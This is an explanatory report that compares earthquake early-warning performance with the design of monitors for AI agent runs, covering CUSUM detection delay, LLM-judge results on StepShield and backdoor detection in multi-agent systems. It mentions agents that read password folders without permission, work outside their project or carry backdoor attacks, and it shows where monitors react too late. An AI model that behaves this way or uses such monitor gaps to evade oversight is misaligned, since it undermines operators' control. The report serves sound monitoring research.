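The two cases differ in distance as well as threshold. A single scenario can show the effect of the threshold alone. Minson and colleagues calculated how much warning San Francisco would get at each threshold if a magnitude 8 earthquake started off the coast of northern California and ruptured the San Andreas fault southward toward the city. The alert times are approximate.

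| Alert threshold | Alert, after rupture starts | Warning time |
|---|---|---|
| **2%g** | 20 s | 48 s |
| **5%g** | 38 s | 33 s |
| **10%g** | 54 s | 19 s |
| **20%g** | 67 s | 8 s |

The predicted shaking in San Francisco eventually reaches 46%g. Residents worried only about very strong shaking could still choose the 2%g alert and get 40 seconds more warning than the 20%g threshold would give them. But 20 seconds into the rupture, the earthquake is only magnitude 7 and still far to the north. Most such ruptures would stop before reaching the city. Anyone who wants 48 seconds of warning for the magnitude 8 earthquake also has to accept alerts for the smaller earthquakes.

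In a 2019 study of imperfect shaking predictions, the same group found that low thresholds catch more of the damaging earthquakes. According to their 2018 calculation, low thresholds also catch them sooner. Minson and colleagues suggest that train operators could accept the extra alerts from a low threshold, since they can slow a train and resume normal service if the shaking stays weak. These alerts would also be infrequent outside aftershock sequences, because moderate earthquakes near any one place are fairly rare.

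The calculated times are optimistic. The researchers assumed unusually fast rupture growth, and ruptures on long faults like the San Andreas may grow more slowly once they span the full depth of the brittle crust. They also assumed that strong shaking arrives with the S-waves. That was usually right in the 48,841 recordings they checked, but 35% had already passed 2%g during the P-waves, compared with only 6% for 20%g. The calculation doesn't cover methods like PLUM that don't estimate magnitude, and Minson and colleagues thought such methods might do better at warning of strong shaking.

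Besides public warnings, JMA issues forecasts for specialist users at a lower threshold, which requires only a predicted intensity of 3 or an estimated magnitude of 3.5. In April 2026, JMA issued public warnings for five earthquakes, all of which produced shaking of intensity 5-lower or more. The first forecast for each came 2.5 to 14.5 seconds before the public warning, with a median of 10.4 seconds.

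For the Sanriku earthquake, the difference was 14.5 seconds. A factory that acted on the first forecast would have had that much longer to stop its machines, but it would have been acting on an estimated magnitude of 4.7, and Japan has hundreds of earthquakes of about that size every year.

### Japan's record in 2025

JMA's *Earthquake Early Warnings Issued in 2025* lists 923 earthquakes for which the agency issued forecasts, including 13 for which it also issued public warnings. It compares the predicted intensity with the highest intensity measured, and separately lists strong earthquakes without a public warning.

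Counting an earthquake as strong if its shaking reached 5-lower, the level that JMA has to predict before it warns the public, there were 15 strong earthquakes. JMA warned of seven and missed eight. The other six public warnings were for earthquakes whose shaking stayed below 5-lower. The lower threshold for forecasts gives a very different result:

| | Alerts in 2025 | Strong earthquakes caught | Alerts without strong shaking |
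|---|---|---|---|
| **Public warnings** | 13 | 7 of 15 | 46% |
| **Forecasts** | 923 | at least 14 of 15 | about 98% |

Weak shaking doesn't make a forecast wrong, because issuing a forecast doesn't mean strong shaking is expected. The 98% false alarm ratio applies to a user who treats every forecast as an alarm for shaking of intensity 5-lower. The user's cost-loss ratio determines whether doing so makes sense. Any one place would face far fewer than 923 alarms, because the forecasts cover the whole country.

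In five of the six warnings without strong shaking, the intensity reached 4, one level below the prediction. The sixth was for an earthquake near Taiwan in December, which produced a maximum of 3 in Japan. Across all 13 warnings, JMA overestimated the maximum intensity eight times, underestimated it three times and got it right twice. Twelve of the predictions were within one level. A prediction can therefore be off by only one level and still fall on the wrong side of an alert threshold.

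JMA's *Review of Earthquake Early Warnings Issued from April 2023 to March 2024* (2024) uses a more lenient definition, counting a warning as false only if the shaking stayed below intensity 4. By that standard, one of the 13 warnings in 2025 was false, or 8% instead of 46%. This definition is reasonable for people in areas where JMA predicted only intensity 4, but it makes JMA's record hard to compare with that of a system that uses the same threshold to issue alerts and to score them.

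The first public warning came between 4.1 and 22.3 seconds after detection, with a median of 11.5. The slower warnings were less reliable, even though JMA had more data by then. Five of the six warnings that came within 7 seconds preceded strong shaking, compared with only two of the seven that took longer than 11 seconds.

JMA issues a warning as soon as the predicted intensity reaches 5-lower, so an obviously dangerous earthquake triggers one early. All seven slow warnings were for earthquakes at sea and predicted a maximum intensity of 5-lower. They were borderline cases that took longer to reach the threshold. Because the fast and slow warnings were for different earthquakes, comparing them doesn't show that waiting made the estimates worse. Measuring the benefit of waiting requires comparing early and late estimates of the same earthquake.

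### The Tokara earthquakes

Seven of the eight missed earthquakes were near the Tokara Islands, a sparsely populated chain south of Kyushu that had a swarm of earthquakes in the summer of 2025. Five of the seven came within a week in July:

| July 2025 | Magnitude | Predicted intensity | Recorded intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2nd** | 5.1 | 4 | 5-lower |
| **3rd** | 5.5 | 4 | 6-lower |
| **5th** | 5.4 | 4 | 5-upper |
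| **6th** | 4.9 | 3 | 5-upper |
| **7th** | 5.1 | 3 | 5-lower |

These were small earthquakes that shook nearby places hard. JMA described a similar problem after the Noto Peninsula earthquakes of January 2024. A magnitude 4.3 aftershock produced shaking of intensity 6-lower at a single instrument, although the predicted maximum intensity was 4. PLUM did not help because it did not use data from that instrument.

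JMA's *Earthquake Early Warnings Issued* for July 2025 shows that JMA came close to not issuing warnings for two Tokara earthquakes. On July 6, the estimated magnitude was 4.9 after 16.6 seconds, 5.6 after 18.0 and 5.2 after 20.4. Only the middle estimate implied shaking that might reach intensity 5-lower, and it triggered the warning. The shaking reached 5-upper. On July 2, a brief magnitude estimate of 6.1 triggered a warning that also proved correct, though the next estimate was 5.4.

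Requiring two consecutive estimates above the threshold can filter out momentary errors, but it would have suppressed both of these correct warnings. Two cases are too few to show whether such a rule would be worthwhile overall.

JMA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) nevertheless puts the accuracy of its intensity predictions at 90% for the fiscal year that ended in March 2026. A prediction for an area counts as accurate if it is within one level of the intensity recorded there. If JMA predicts 4 and the shaking reaches 5-lower, the prediction counts as accurate even though the public got no warning. Three of the eight misses in 2025 were of this kind.

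The 2026 figures look better so far. JMA issued 20 public warnings from January through July, and its August report lists one more. It also issued 802 forecasts over those eight months. Thirteen of the warnings came in April, June, July and August, and strong shaking followed 12 of them. JMA's reports for the same four months list three strong earthquakes without warnings. The improvement may be partly luck, since the numbers are small and there was no comparable swarm around remote islands.

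Even the correct warnings sometimes underestimated the shaking. JMA's report for June 2026 lists a magnitude 7.2 earthquake off Iwate, in northeastern Japan. The agency issued a warning 4.7 seconds after detecting it. The predicted maximum intensity was 5-lower, but the recorded maximum was 6-upper, three levels higher.

### When earthquakes overlap

From October 2007 to March 2024, the Japan Meteorological Agency issued 298 public warnings. By the agency's lenient definition, 60 of them (20%) were false. It also missed 92 of 257 strong earthquakes (36%).

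Of the 60 false warnings, 48 came in the three fiscal years from April 2010 to March 2013, when the false shares were 44%, 38% and 40%. In the rest of the record, only 12 of 180 warnings were false, or about 7%. Before March 2011, JMA had never issued more than nine public warnings in a year. After the magnitude 9.0 earthquake on March 11, its total for 2011 reached 97, with 45 of them in March.

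JMA attributes many of the overestimates to earthquakes that happened at almost the same time. Its software treated signals from two or more earthquakes as one, and the combined signal implied much stronger shaking than any of them would cause. The agency also missed 20 of the 36 strong earthquakes in the fiscal year that ended in March 2011. Raising the warning threshold would have reduced false warnings but increased misses, and lowering it would have done the reverse, so JMA needed better software to reduce both. It excluded small earthquakes from the calculation in August 2011 and introduced a new method of locating earthquakes in 2016.

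Treating separate earthquakes as one has also produced an early warning by luck. On January 1, 2024, a magnitude 5.9 earthquake struck the Noto Peninsula 13 seconds before one of magnitude 7.6. JMA's software handled them as a single event, and the first public warning went out 6.5 seconds before the larger earthquake started.

Five months later, the software seriously overestimated a single earthquake on Noto. According to JMA's *Review of the Earthquake Early Warning for the Noto Earthquake of June 3, 2024*, the first warning, 4.8 seconds after detection, used an estimated magnitude of 6.5. Half a second later, the estimate rose to 7.4, and JMA predicted shaking of at least intensity 4 in 56 areas across 26 prefectures. The earthquake was magnitude 6.0, and only three areas recorded shaking that strong.

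Noguchi's *Earthquake Early Warnings in 2024 and the Response to the June 3 Overestimate* attributes the overestimate to a location error. The software briefly placed the source under Toyama Bay, at a depth of 30 kilometers. It therefore expected the S-waves later than they came, and applied a formula meant for P-waves to their larger motion. The error sharply lowered JMA's accuracy score for the month. The score for that fiscal year was 72%, compared with 86% the year before and 90% the year after. The estimate based on an extra half second of data was much worse, although more data normally improves an estimate.

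### An alert for an earthquake that did not happen

On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert sent phones an alert for a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that never happened. The alert reached people as far away as the San Francisco Bay Area, hundreds of miles from the supposed source.

USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) preliminarily attributes the false alert to data from five seismic stations near the California–Nevada border, which the software interpreted as an earthquake. Three stations produced false readings because of faulty communications between Reno and the processing centers, a fourth had a malfunctioning seismometer, and the fifth, in an urban area, picked up local noise. Such noise is common at urban stations but rarely strong enough to matter. USGS found that ShakeAlert's safeguards against signals like these were insufficient.

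Requiring several stations to agree protects well against false alarms only if the stations fail independently. Suppose an alert needs five stations, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false reading at any given moment. If they fail independently, the chance of five false readings at once is one in a thousand trillion. If one communications fault, also with a one-in-a-thousand chance, can corrupt three stations at once, a false alert needs only three independent faults, which has a chance of one in a billion. That is still tiny for a single moment, but it is a million times more likely, and the system runs continuously.

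Six days after the alert, five members of Congress wrote to USGS (Mullin, Swalwell et al., 2025). They asked why several stations had reported shaking that never occurred, and what checks ShakeAlert applies to unusual readings before it alerts the public. They also asked how USGS was working with local emergency managers and what criteria determine whether an alert goes out. In January, USGS answered the first question and, on the second, promised to change how the software recognizes false triggers while keeping detection and delivery extremely fast.

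Most of Japan's false alarms overestimate the shaking from a real earthquake, whereas the Carson City alert was for an earthquake that never happened. When JMA warns of intensity 5-lower and the shaking reaches only 4, it is because the warning went out before anyone could know exactly how strong the shaking would be. A lower threshold produces more of these alarms, but also earlier warnings and fewer misses. An alert for a nonexistent earthquake does not have these benefits. Raising the threshold would have prevented the Carson City alert only if it had also suppressed alerts for real magnitude 5.9 earthquakes.

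Waiting could still have helped, because a real earthquake of that size would soon have shaken many more stations, and the absence of shaking there would have revealed the error. Speed therefore contributes to both kinds of false alarm, but better checks and independent data links can reduce alerts for nonexistent earthquakes while delaying real alerts less than waiting would.

Some false alarms about real earthquakes are also avoidable. The June 2024 warning overstated an earthquake because of a location error, and most of the false warnings after March 2011 came from a period when the software was confusing separate earthquakes. JMA could address both problems without giving up warning time.

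The operator of an agent monitor would also need to distinguish false alarms that come with acting early from those caused by faults in the monitor. An agent might search a folder of passwords without permission and then do nothing with them. Stopping it early is a false alarm if the operator cares only about leaks, but an operator who wants to act before a leak can't avoid some stops like this. If the monitor instead mixed up the logs of two agents and flagged a command that neither had issued, the operator should fix the logging. Raising the alert threshold would delay warnings about real leaks and leave the fault in place.

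## How detection delay and false alarms trade off in an agent's run

An agent monitor gets its evidence one step at a time, and after each step it must either raise an alert or wait for more evidence. Statisticians call this problem sequential detection, or quickest change detection. Their early work on it came from factory quality control, and their theory can be used to calculate how many extra steps a monitor must wait to reduce false alarms.

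In the oldest method, Walter Shewhart's control chart, an inspector plots each measurement and raises the alarm the first time one falls outside set limits. Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012) point out in *Quickest Change Detection* that this method ignores past measurements and can be very slow to detect small changes. An agent monitor that judges each step alone has the same weakness. It can catch a command to delete a database, but it may miss an agent that goes wrong through a series of mildly suspicious steps.

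### Adding up weak evidence

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding the evidence up. His method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, keeps a running total and repeats the same procedure at every step:

1. Divide the probability of seeing this step after a violation has begun by the probability of seeing it in normal work, and take the natural logarithm. This is the log-likelihood ratio. It is positive if the step points toward harm and negative if it points away.
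2. Add the result to the running total.
3. If the total is below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alert if the total has reached a chosen height, h.

Suppose an agent touches files outside its project folder on 10% of its steps when working normally and on 50% once it has started to misbehave. A step outside the folder adds ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61 to the total, and any other step subtracts 0.59. Nine steps might go like this:

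| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside the folder?** | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| **Running total** | 0 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 0.43 | 0 | 1.61 | 3.22 | 2.63 | 4.24 |

The total falls back after the single outside step at the start but climbs during the cluster at the end. The reset prevents earlier good behavior from offsetting later evidence of a violation. Without it, thirty normal steps would leave the total at about −11 on average, and a violation would have to add about 11 just to bring it back to zero.

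The choice of h trades detection speed against false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with simulated data whose average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too little to see on a plot. CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change with h at 2, but would have given a false alarm at observation 112 with h at 1.

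### What fewer false alarms cost

Statisticians measure false alarms in this setting by the average run length, the average time a detector operates between false alarms when nothing is wrong. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with the length of an agent's run. Two results connect it to delay:

**average run length ≥ e^h**

**delay ≈ h ÷ average evidence per step after onset**

The first result holds because, in normal work, the likelihood ratio for any series of steps averages 1, so the chance that it ever reaches e^h is at most 1 in e^h. CUSUM in effect starts a new test at every step, and on average at least e^h steps pass before one of those tests gives a false alarm. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how he used this kind of argument in 1971.

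The second result comes roughly from dividing h by the average evidence per step, since after onset the total climbs by that amount per step, on average, until it reaches h. In the file example, half the steps add 1.61 and half subtract 0.59, so the average is about 0.5 per step.

Lorden also proved that when false alarms are rare, no method with the same average run length as CUSUM can have a much shorter worst-case delay. George Moustakides later showed that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's measure.

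An operator who will accept one false alarm per 100,000 steps needs h to be ln(100,000), or about 11.5. At 0.5 units of evidence per step, the delay is about 23 steps. Cutting false alarms by another factor of ten raises h by 2.3, which adds only about 5 steps. The table applies the same formulas to other cases:

| Steps between false alarms | Height h | Delay at 0.1 units per step | Delay at 0.5 units | Delay at 2 units |
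|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100** | 4.6 | 46 steps | 9 steps | 2 steps |
| **1,000** | 6.9 | 69 steps | 14 steps | 3 steps |
| **100,000** | 11.5 | 115 steps | 23 steps | 6 steps |
| **1,000,000** | 13.8 | 138 steps | 28 steps | 7 steps |

Delay depends much more on the quality of the evidence than on how strict the operator is about false alarms. Cutting false alarms from one per 100 steps to one per million triples the delay, while reducing the evidence from 2 units per step to 0.1 multiplies it by twenty.

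A delay of 23 readings might not matter for a machine that produces thousands an hour, but the coding-agent runs in the StepShield dataset average only 12.7 steps, and the violation starts partway through. A CUSUM monitor that gains 0.5 units of evidence per step would usually not reach the threshold of 11.5 before the run ended. Even if the agent in the file example went outside its folder on every step after onset, the total would take 8 steps to reach the threshold.

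To raise an alert within three steps at that height, a monitor would need about 3.8 units per step, which means each step would typically have to be 46 times as likely after a violation as in normal work. Accumulating weak evidence is more promising in runs of several hundred steps, provided that the first steps after a violation begins do little harm.

### Why short runs complicate the numbers

CUSUM's guarantees depend on the designer knowing how likely each kind of step is before and after onset. *Online Change-Point Detection with Persistent Laplacian Features* (Nie and Yue, 2026) notes that the optimality result no longer applies when these probabilities are not fully known. Nobody knows them for agents, so designers have to use an estimated score. The average run length may then fall well short of e^h, and only testing the monitor on normal runs can show whether it does.

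Agent steps also depend on one another. An agent that opens one file outside its folder may open four more for the same innocent reason, such as to read a shared library. CUSUM would treat these as five independent pieces of evidence and add 8 units. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore suggests looking for a change in how each observation depends on the ones before it.

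A monitor can have a long average run length and still interrupt many normal runs. For example, a monitor might have a 50% chance of a false alarm on its first step and otherwise operate for 200,000 steps without one. Its average run length is about 100,000 steps, but if it restarts with every new agent run, it will interrupt half of all normal runs.

*Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) analyzes a class of detectors for which, given a guaranteed average run length of b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t steps is at most t/b. With b at 100,000, a 13-step run would have at most a 0.013% chance of a false alarm. The class includes detectors similar to CUSUM, but the guarantee requires a valid model of normal behavior. In *Learn then Bet* (2026), a monitor learns its rules for interrupting agents under an error budget, which controls the balance between false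 interventions and detection.

Short runs make the average run length hard to measure, too. Suppose a monitor watches 1,000 normal runs of 13 steps each and gives one false alarm, at step 7. Averaging only over runs with an alarm gives an average run length of 7 steps, although the monitor gave only one false alarm in about 13,000 steps. The same mistake makes delays look shorter than they are, because it leaves out runs that end before the monitor reacts.

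Miyagawa and Ebihara (2026), in *Accurate Evaluation of Quickest Changepoint Detectors via Non-parametric Survival Analysis*, use a method from medical statistics to account for runs that end without an alarm. They treat such a run like a patient who is still alive when a study closes. The time to an alarm is unknown, but it is at least the length of the run. The method cannot give estimates beyond the longest run in the data, so estimating an average run length of 100,000 steps from 13-step runs still requires an assumption, such as a constant false alarm rate per step.

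### How quickly tested monitors react

Felicia and colleagues used 216 runs for their main test of monitors on StepShield, all based on incident patterns kept out of the monitors' development. Half the runs were harmful, and the rest were harmless runs of the same tasks. Each monitor saw one proposed step at a time, before the step would have executed, and only the monitor's first flag in each run counted.

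The benchmark's main timing measure is the early intervention rate, the share of caught runs in which the alert came at onset or within the next three steps. This rate leaves out harmful runs that the monitor missed, so the last column below multiplies it by recall to give the share of all harmful runs caught early.

| Monitor | Recall | False positive rate | Early intervention rate | Harmful runs caught early |
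|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1-mini as judge** | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | 85% |
| **o4-mini as judge** | 88% | 0.9% | 0.97 | 85% |
| **Claude Opus 4 as judge** | 93% | 5.6% | 0.93 | 86% |
| **Rule list, then judge if unsure** | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | 30% |
| **Rule list (847 text patterns)** | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | 20% |

The rule list's recall looks respectable, but its early intervention rate was no better than the 0.24 expected from flagging every run at a random step. Its patterns match code that appears throughout ordinary work, so most of its alerts were unrelated to the violation. The combined monitor had the same problem because it used the rule list as a low-compute first filter.

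Felicia and colleagues favor GPT-4.1-mini for its high recall and low price. But o4-mini caught about as many runs early as GPT-4.1-mini did, roughly 92 of the 108, with one false alarm instead of six. GPT-4.1-mini's extra catches came too late or before the violation had started. An operator who cares mainly about stopping harm in time might therefore prefer o4-mini, although one false alarm in 108 runs is too few to estimate its false alarm rate precisely. All three judges are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

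GPT-4.1-mini's median delay was zero steps, so it typically flagged a violation at the step where it occurred and did not need to accumulate evidence. Its false positive rate was 5.6% per run, or about one false alarm every 220 steps if its clean runs had the dataset's average length. That is far more frequent than one per 100,000 steps, and corresponds to a CUSUM threshold h of about 5.4 instead of 11.5. The test does not show how fast the judge would be at a much stricter setting.

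The same judge did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs, where it caught 62% of harmful runs, flagged 36.4% of clean ones and had an early intervention rate of 0.59. It therefore caught 37% of harmful runs early, compared with 85% in the main test. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to the templates that the larger set shares with the runs used to develop the detection patterns. Shared templates explain why the rule list gave fewer false alarms on the larger set, but it is less clear why the judge did so much worse. The 0.89 may be optimistic for new kinds of runs.

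On the larger set, the early intervention rate fell from 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20. Longer runs may be harder to judge, but some of the drop comes from how the rate is measured, because in a five-step run any alert after onset must come within three steps. Showing the judge the previous five steps worked better than showing it only the current step (0.59 against 0.52) or the whole history (0.55).

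The share of catches that count as timely also depends on the choice of three steps. On the larger set, only 34% of the judge's catches would count as timely if an operator could respond within one step, compared with 91% if the operator had ten steps to respond.

All of these results come from coding agents only, in runs that AI models wrote to order, and flags before onset earned no credit.

Some studies instead report how much of a run has passed when the monitor intervenes. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) tested a monitor that detects when coding agents are stuck in loops. On one set of runs, it intervened after 32% of the run on average, with 85.9% precision and 95.5% recall. However, its precision was only 1.02 times what flagging every run would have achieved, because about 84% of those runs failed. Intervening a third of the way through a run is not evidence of good timing if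 the monitor barely distinguishes runs that will fail from runs that will succeed.

### Better evidence or more patience

A designer can speed up detection by getting more evidence from each step or by combining the evidence across steps more efficiently. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) measured the two effects separately for a related problem, catching a language model as it starts to write something its source documents do not support. Each step in that problem is a token, which is a word or piece of a word. The test covered 2,700 answers, 943 of which contained at least one unsupported passage.

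At one false alarm per 100 tokens, a simple linear score for each token took an average of 30.8 tokens to detect the onset, counting only the onsets it caught. A more flexible score, still for each token separately, cut the delay by 12.9 tokens to 17.9, and accumulating that score with CUSUM cut it by another 4.5 to 13.4. A neural network that also read the earlier tokens reached 11.5, but this gain over CUSUM was within the margin of error.

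None of these monitors was good enough for practical use. The unsupported passages averaged about 11 tokens, so even the fastest monitor typically raised its alert as the passage was ending, and it caught only 24% of onsets. When Itkin counted each miss as an alert at the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens.

The limit of one false alarm per 100 tokens was also loose, because answers averaged about 120 tokens and so could have more than one each. Limiting false alarms to 1% of accurate answers would mean about one per 12,000 tokens, and the CUSUM formula suggests that this would roughly double the delay.

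Accumulating evidence across steps helps an agent monitor more when the run continues longer after a failure begins. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor on normal runs to predict measurements of the agent's next step, and used CUSUM to add up the prediction errors. Dubey compared it with a simpler, memoryless monitor on 1,002 runs containing deliberately introduced failures such as loops and repeated tool errors. The CUSUM monitor's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when the run had at most three steps left after the failure began, 14 points higher with four to eight steps left, and 40 points higher with nine or more. The two monitors also scored steps differently, so accumulation may not account for the whole gap.

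Many failures don't leave that much time. In an outside benchmark with 771 failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the failure's onset, and only 7% had nine or more steps left. When false alarms were limited to 5% of runs, the CUSUM monitor caught 4.8% of the failures.

Some failures could be caught with a better check, without accumulating evidence. Dubey wrote a program that recalculated the totals in an agent's answer from the data the agent's tools had returned. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 correct runs, while the statistical monitor caught 54% and gave 11 false alarms. Such a program works only where there is a definite answer to check.

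*Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) reports much faster detection in multi-agent systems. The team logged 2,082 runs averaging 14 steps, including 428 successful attacks. With false alarms limited to about 1% of the runs that the attack had not touched, their monitor flagged 99.5% of the successful attacks, with a median of 12 steps remaining. It flagged almost none before the attack began.

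The 1% figure excludes runs in which an attack began but failed. With those runs included, the monitor flagged 27.6% of runs without a successful attack. An operator might well want to know about failed attacks, so whether alerts on them count as false alarms depends on what the alerts are for.

An earlier version of the monitor, trained only on complete runs, was slower but shows the trade-off clearly. Its false alarm figures include failed attacks:

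| Alert threshold | Attacks caught | Median step of first alert | Median steps remaining | Share of other runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 99.1% | 8 | 5 | 10.5% |
| **0.75** | 94.9% | 9 | 4 | 5.2% |
| **0.9** | 86.0% | 11 | 3 | 2.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 cut false alarms by a factor of about four and delayed the first alert by three steps. The CUSUM formula predicts the same delay if evidence accumulates at 0.5 units per step. The match may be a coincidence, since the monitor does not use CUSUM and caught fewer attacks at the higher threshold.

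The attacks in this study left obvious traces, and a monitor that saw only the current step did about as well as one that read the whole run so far. When Fernandez Arias and colleagues removed the most obvious trace and kept the same false alarm budget, the detection rate of the monitor that read the whole run fell to 44% with a smaller set of measurements and 65% with a larger set. The monitor that saw only the current step had rates of 30% and 78%, so access to earlier steps improved detection only with the smaller set.

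A threshold that works for one kind of agent may be useless for another. Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained a monitor on agents using one set of tools and tested it on agents using another. It still tended to give attacked runs higher scores than normal ones, but its threshold was so far off that it caught essentially no attacks. Dubey's monitor, calibrated on one AI model, instead flagged 75% of another model's normal runs. Recalibrating it on normal runs of the new model restored its ability to tell failures from normal runs.

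### Counting steps or seconds

Many monitors gradually discount old evidence so that an odd step doesn't count against an agent forever. If the discount depends on elapsed time, the monitor's behavior depends on how fast the agent works. Modgil (2026) demonstrated this in *Bistable by Construction* by replaying 20 debugging runs with different pauses between steps. The monitor's score rose with each sign of trouble and decayed with a half-life of 150 seconds. The monitor raised an alert at every step where its score was at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

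| Seconds between steps | Runs with any alert | Median alerts per run |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20 of 20 | 18 |
| **5** | 19 of 20 | 16 |
| **15** | 14 of 20 | 4 |
| **30** | 5 of 20 | 0 |
| **60** | 1 of 20 | 0 |
| **150 or more** | 0 of 20 | 0 |

The agents took the same actions in every row, but the monitor raised alarms almost constantly when steps were one second apart and almost never when they were a minute apart.

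A simpler monitor from the same study shows why. It adds 0.15 to the score for each error and uses the same half-life. If 30% of steps produce an error, the score gains an average of 0.045 per step. With 1.5 seconds between steps, the score loses only 0.7% of its value in each pause, so it climbs past 0.7 after about 17 steps. With 60 seconds between steps, it loses 24% in each pause and levels off at an average of about 0.19.

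CUSUM subtracts a fixed amount per step, however long the step takes, so Modgil's CUSUM monitor gave identical alerts at every speed. It was not a good monitor, though, because it typically fired 26 times per run.

Another version of the monitor fired only when the score rose past the threshold, and could not fire again until the score had dropped well below it. This reduced the alerts to between zero and three per run, but they did not match the points where people thought someone should step in. In Modgil's earlier work, three trained annotators agreed on those points only slightly more than chance would predict. StepShield's reviewers agreed far more closely on where violations began, probably because its runs contain violations planted at a definite step.

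Modgil also timed a small, fast model in five debugging sessions and found a median of 1.53 seconds between steps. At that speed, the clock-based monitor would sound constantly. A later correction to the paper reports that larger models in a commercial coding tool worked more slowly, and that in their shorter sessions the score never built up enough to cause a constant alarm. Long test suites or waits for human approval could slow an agent so much that the monitor would never sound.

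Counting evidence in steps avoids this problem, but human response time is still measured in seconds. At 1.53 seconds per step, StepShield's three-step window lasts less than 5 seconds. An automatic pause could work in that time, but a human reviewer would barely have begun to read the alert. A CUSUM delay of 23 steps would last about 35 seconds for the same agent, and 23 minutes for one that takes a minute per step.

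## Blind zones, where warnings arrive too late

A monitor that takes 35 seconds to raise an alert is fast enough if the harm is an hour away, but too slow if the harm takes one second. Seismologists can map the area where earthquake alerts arrive too late, which is called the blind zone.

### Adding up the delays

ShakeAlert was already operating on July 4, 2019, when a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck near Ridgecrest, in the California desert. It issued its first alert 6.9 seconds after the earthquake began, according to its performance report (ShakeAlert, 2019). By then the S-waves had spread about 25 kilometers, and had passed Ridgecrest, 17 kilometers from the epicenter, about two seconds earlier. According to USGS, the area with the most damage received no warning. Los Angeles, 195 kilometers away, had 48 seconds before the waves arrived, but the shaking expected there was so weak that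 people often don't notice it.

The alert also took time to reach people. Jeff McGuire and Robert de Groot of USGS, writing for ShakeAlert (2024), assume a delivery time of 1 second over the internet or WiFi, 4 seconds for a phone app on a cellular network, and 8 seconds for the federal government's Wireless Emergency Alerts. The table adds these delivery times to the time of the Ridgecrest alert and uses an S-wave speed of 3.5 kilometers per second. The last column adds five seconds for people to react.

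| | Time since earthquake began | Radius of blind zone | Radius with 5 s to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert issued** | 6.9 s | 24 km | 42 km |
| **Received over internet or WiFi** | 7.9 s | 28 km | 45 km |
| **Received by phone app, cellular** | 10.9 s | 38 km | 56 km |
| **Received as Wireless Emergency Alert** | 14.9 s | 52 km | 70 km |

The blind zone's radius almost triples from the first figure to the last, and its area grows more than eightfold. The zone can be even bigger in a larger earthquake because, as Minson and colleagues calculated, the system may have to wait for the rupture to grow before it can predict strong shaking.

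### Northridge, second by second

The 1994 Northridge earthquake began deep beneath the San Fernando Valley, a heavily populated part of Los Angeles. It killed 57 people and injured more than 9,000. McGuire and de Groot worked out how today's ShakeAlert warning system would perform in the same earthquake. The first waves take about 5 seconds to reach the surface, and the system needs about another second to receive and process the data. The first alert goes out at 6 seconds, with an estimated magnitude of about 5.5 instead of the final 6.7. It reaches the fastest users at 7 seconds, after severe shaking has hit the San Fernando Valley.

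| Place | Distance from epicenter | Alert arrives by | Time before severe shaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **San Fernando Valley** | closest | any route | none |
| **Santa Monica** | 21 km | internet | about 10 s |
| **Downtown Los Angeles** | 32 km | phone app, cellular | 5–10 s |
| **Los Angeles Harbor** | 56 km | internet | 15–20 s |
| **Anaheim** | 77 km | phone app, cellular | about 15 s (strong shaking) |

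People who need five seconds to react would have up to five seconds left in downtown Los Angeles. Many of the worst injuries in 1994 were in the San Fernando Valley, where people would have had no usable warning. The earthquake struck at 4:30 in the morning, and people who are asleep probably need more than five seconds to react.

These figures are more favorable than those in David Wald's earlier reconstruction, in which only the most lightly shaken areas had usable warning. Wald measured warning time until the shaking started, whereas McGuire and de Groot measured it until the shaking became severe, which can be several seconds later. In both reconstructions, the worst-hit area gets no warning.

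### The strongest shaking gets the shortest warning

*How often can Earthquake Early Warning systems alert sites* (Meier, Kodera and colleagues, 2020) tested how often warnings could arrive in time by running three warning programs on data from 219 Japanese earthquakes. Most places with moderate or strong shaking could get at least a few seconds of warning. Where that shaking came from a shallow earthquake in the Earth's crust, the kind that strikes beneath towns, about half of the places could get more than five seconds. Where these shallow earthquakes caused severe or extreme shaking, fewer than 20% of the places could get an alert in time.

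More encouragingly, Nadin's *How good is earthquake early warning?*, an article about the same research, reports that about half of all the most strongly shaken places would have at least five seconds of warning. That figure combines every type of earthquake, and very large offshore earthquakes probably raise it because they shake many places hard from far enough away to allow a warning. The 20% figure is the relevant one for somebody living above a shallow fault, but it comes from crustal earthquakes no larger than magnitude 7.0, so it may not apply to a long rupture on a fault like the San Andreas.

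*Analysis of Relationships Between Warning Time Provided by JMA Earthquake Early Warning* (Kumano, Jiao and Nojima, 2025) compared warning times in six recent major earthquakes with maps of shaking and population. Areas with stronger shaking generally had less warning. In the inland earthquakes, alerts were likely to come too late for the strongly shaken areas around the epicenter, but in the offshore ones even strongly shaken areas could get useful warning time. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) tells the public much the same in its guidance on the warnings.

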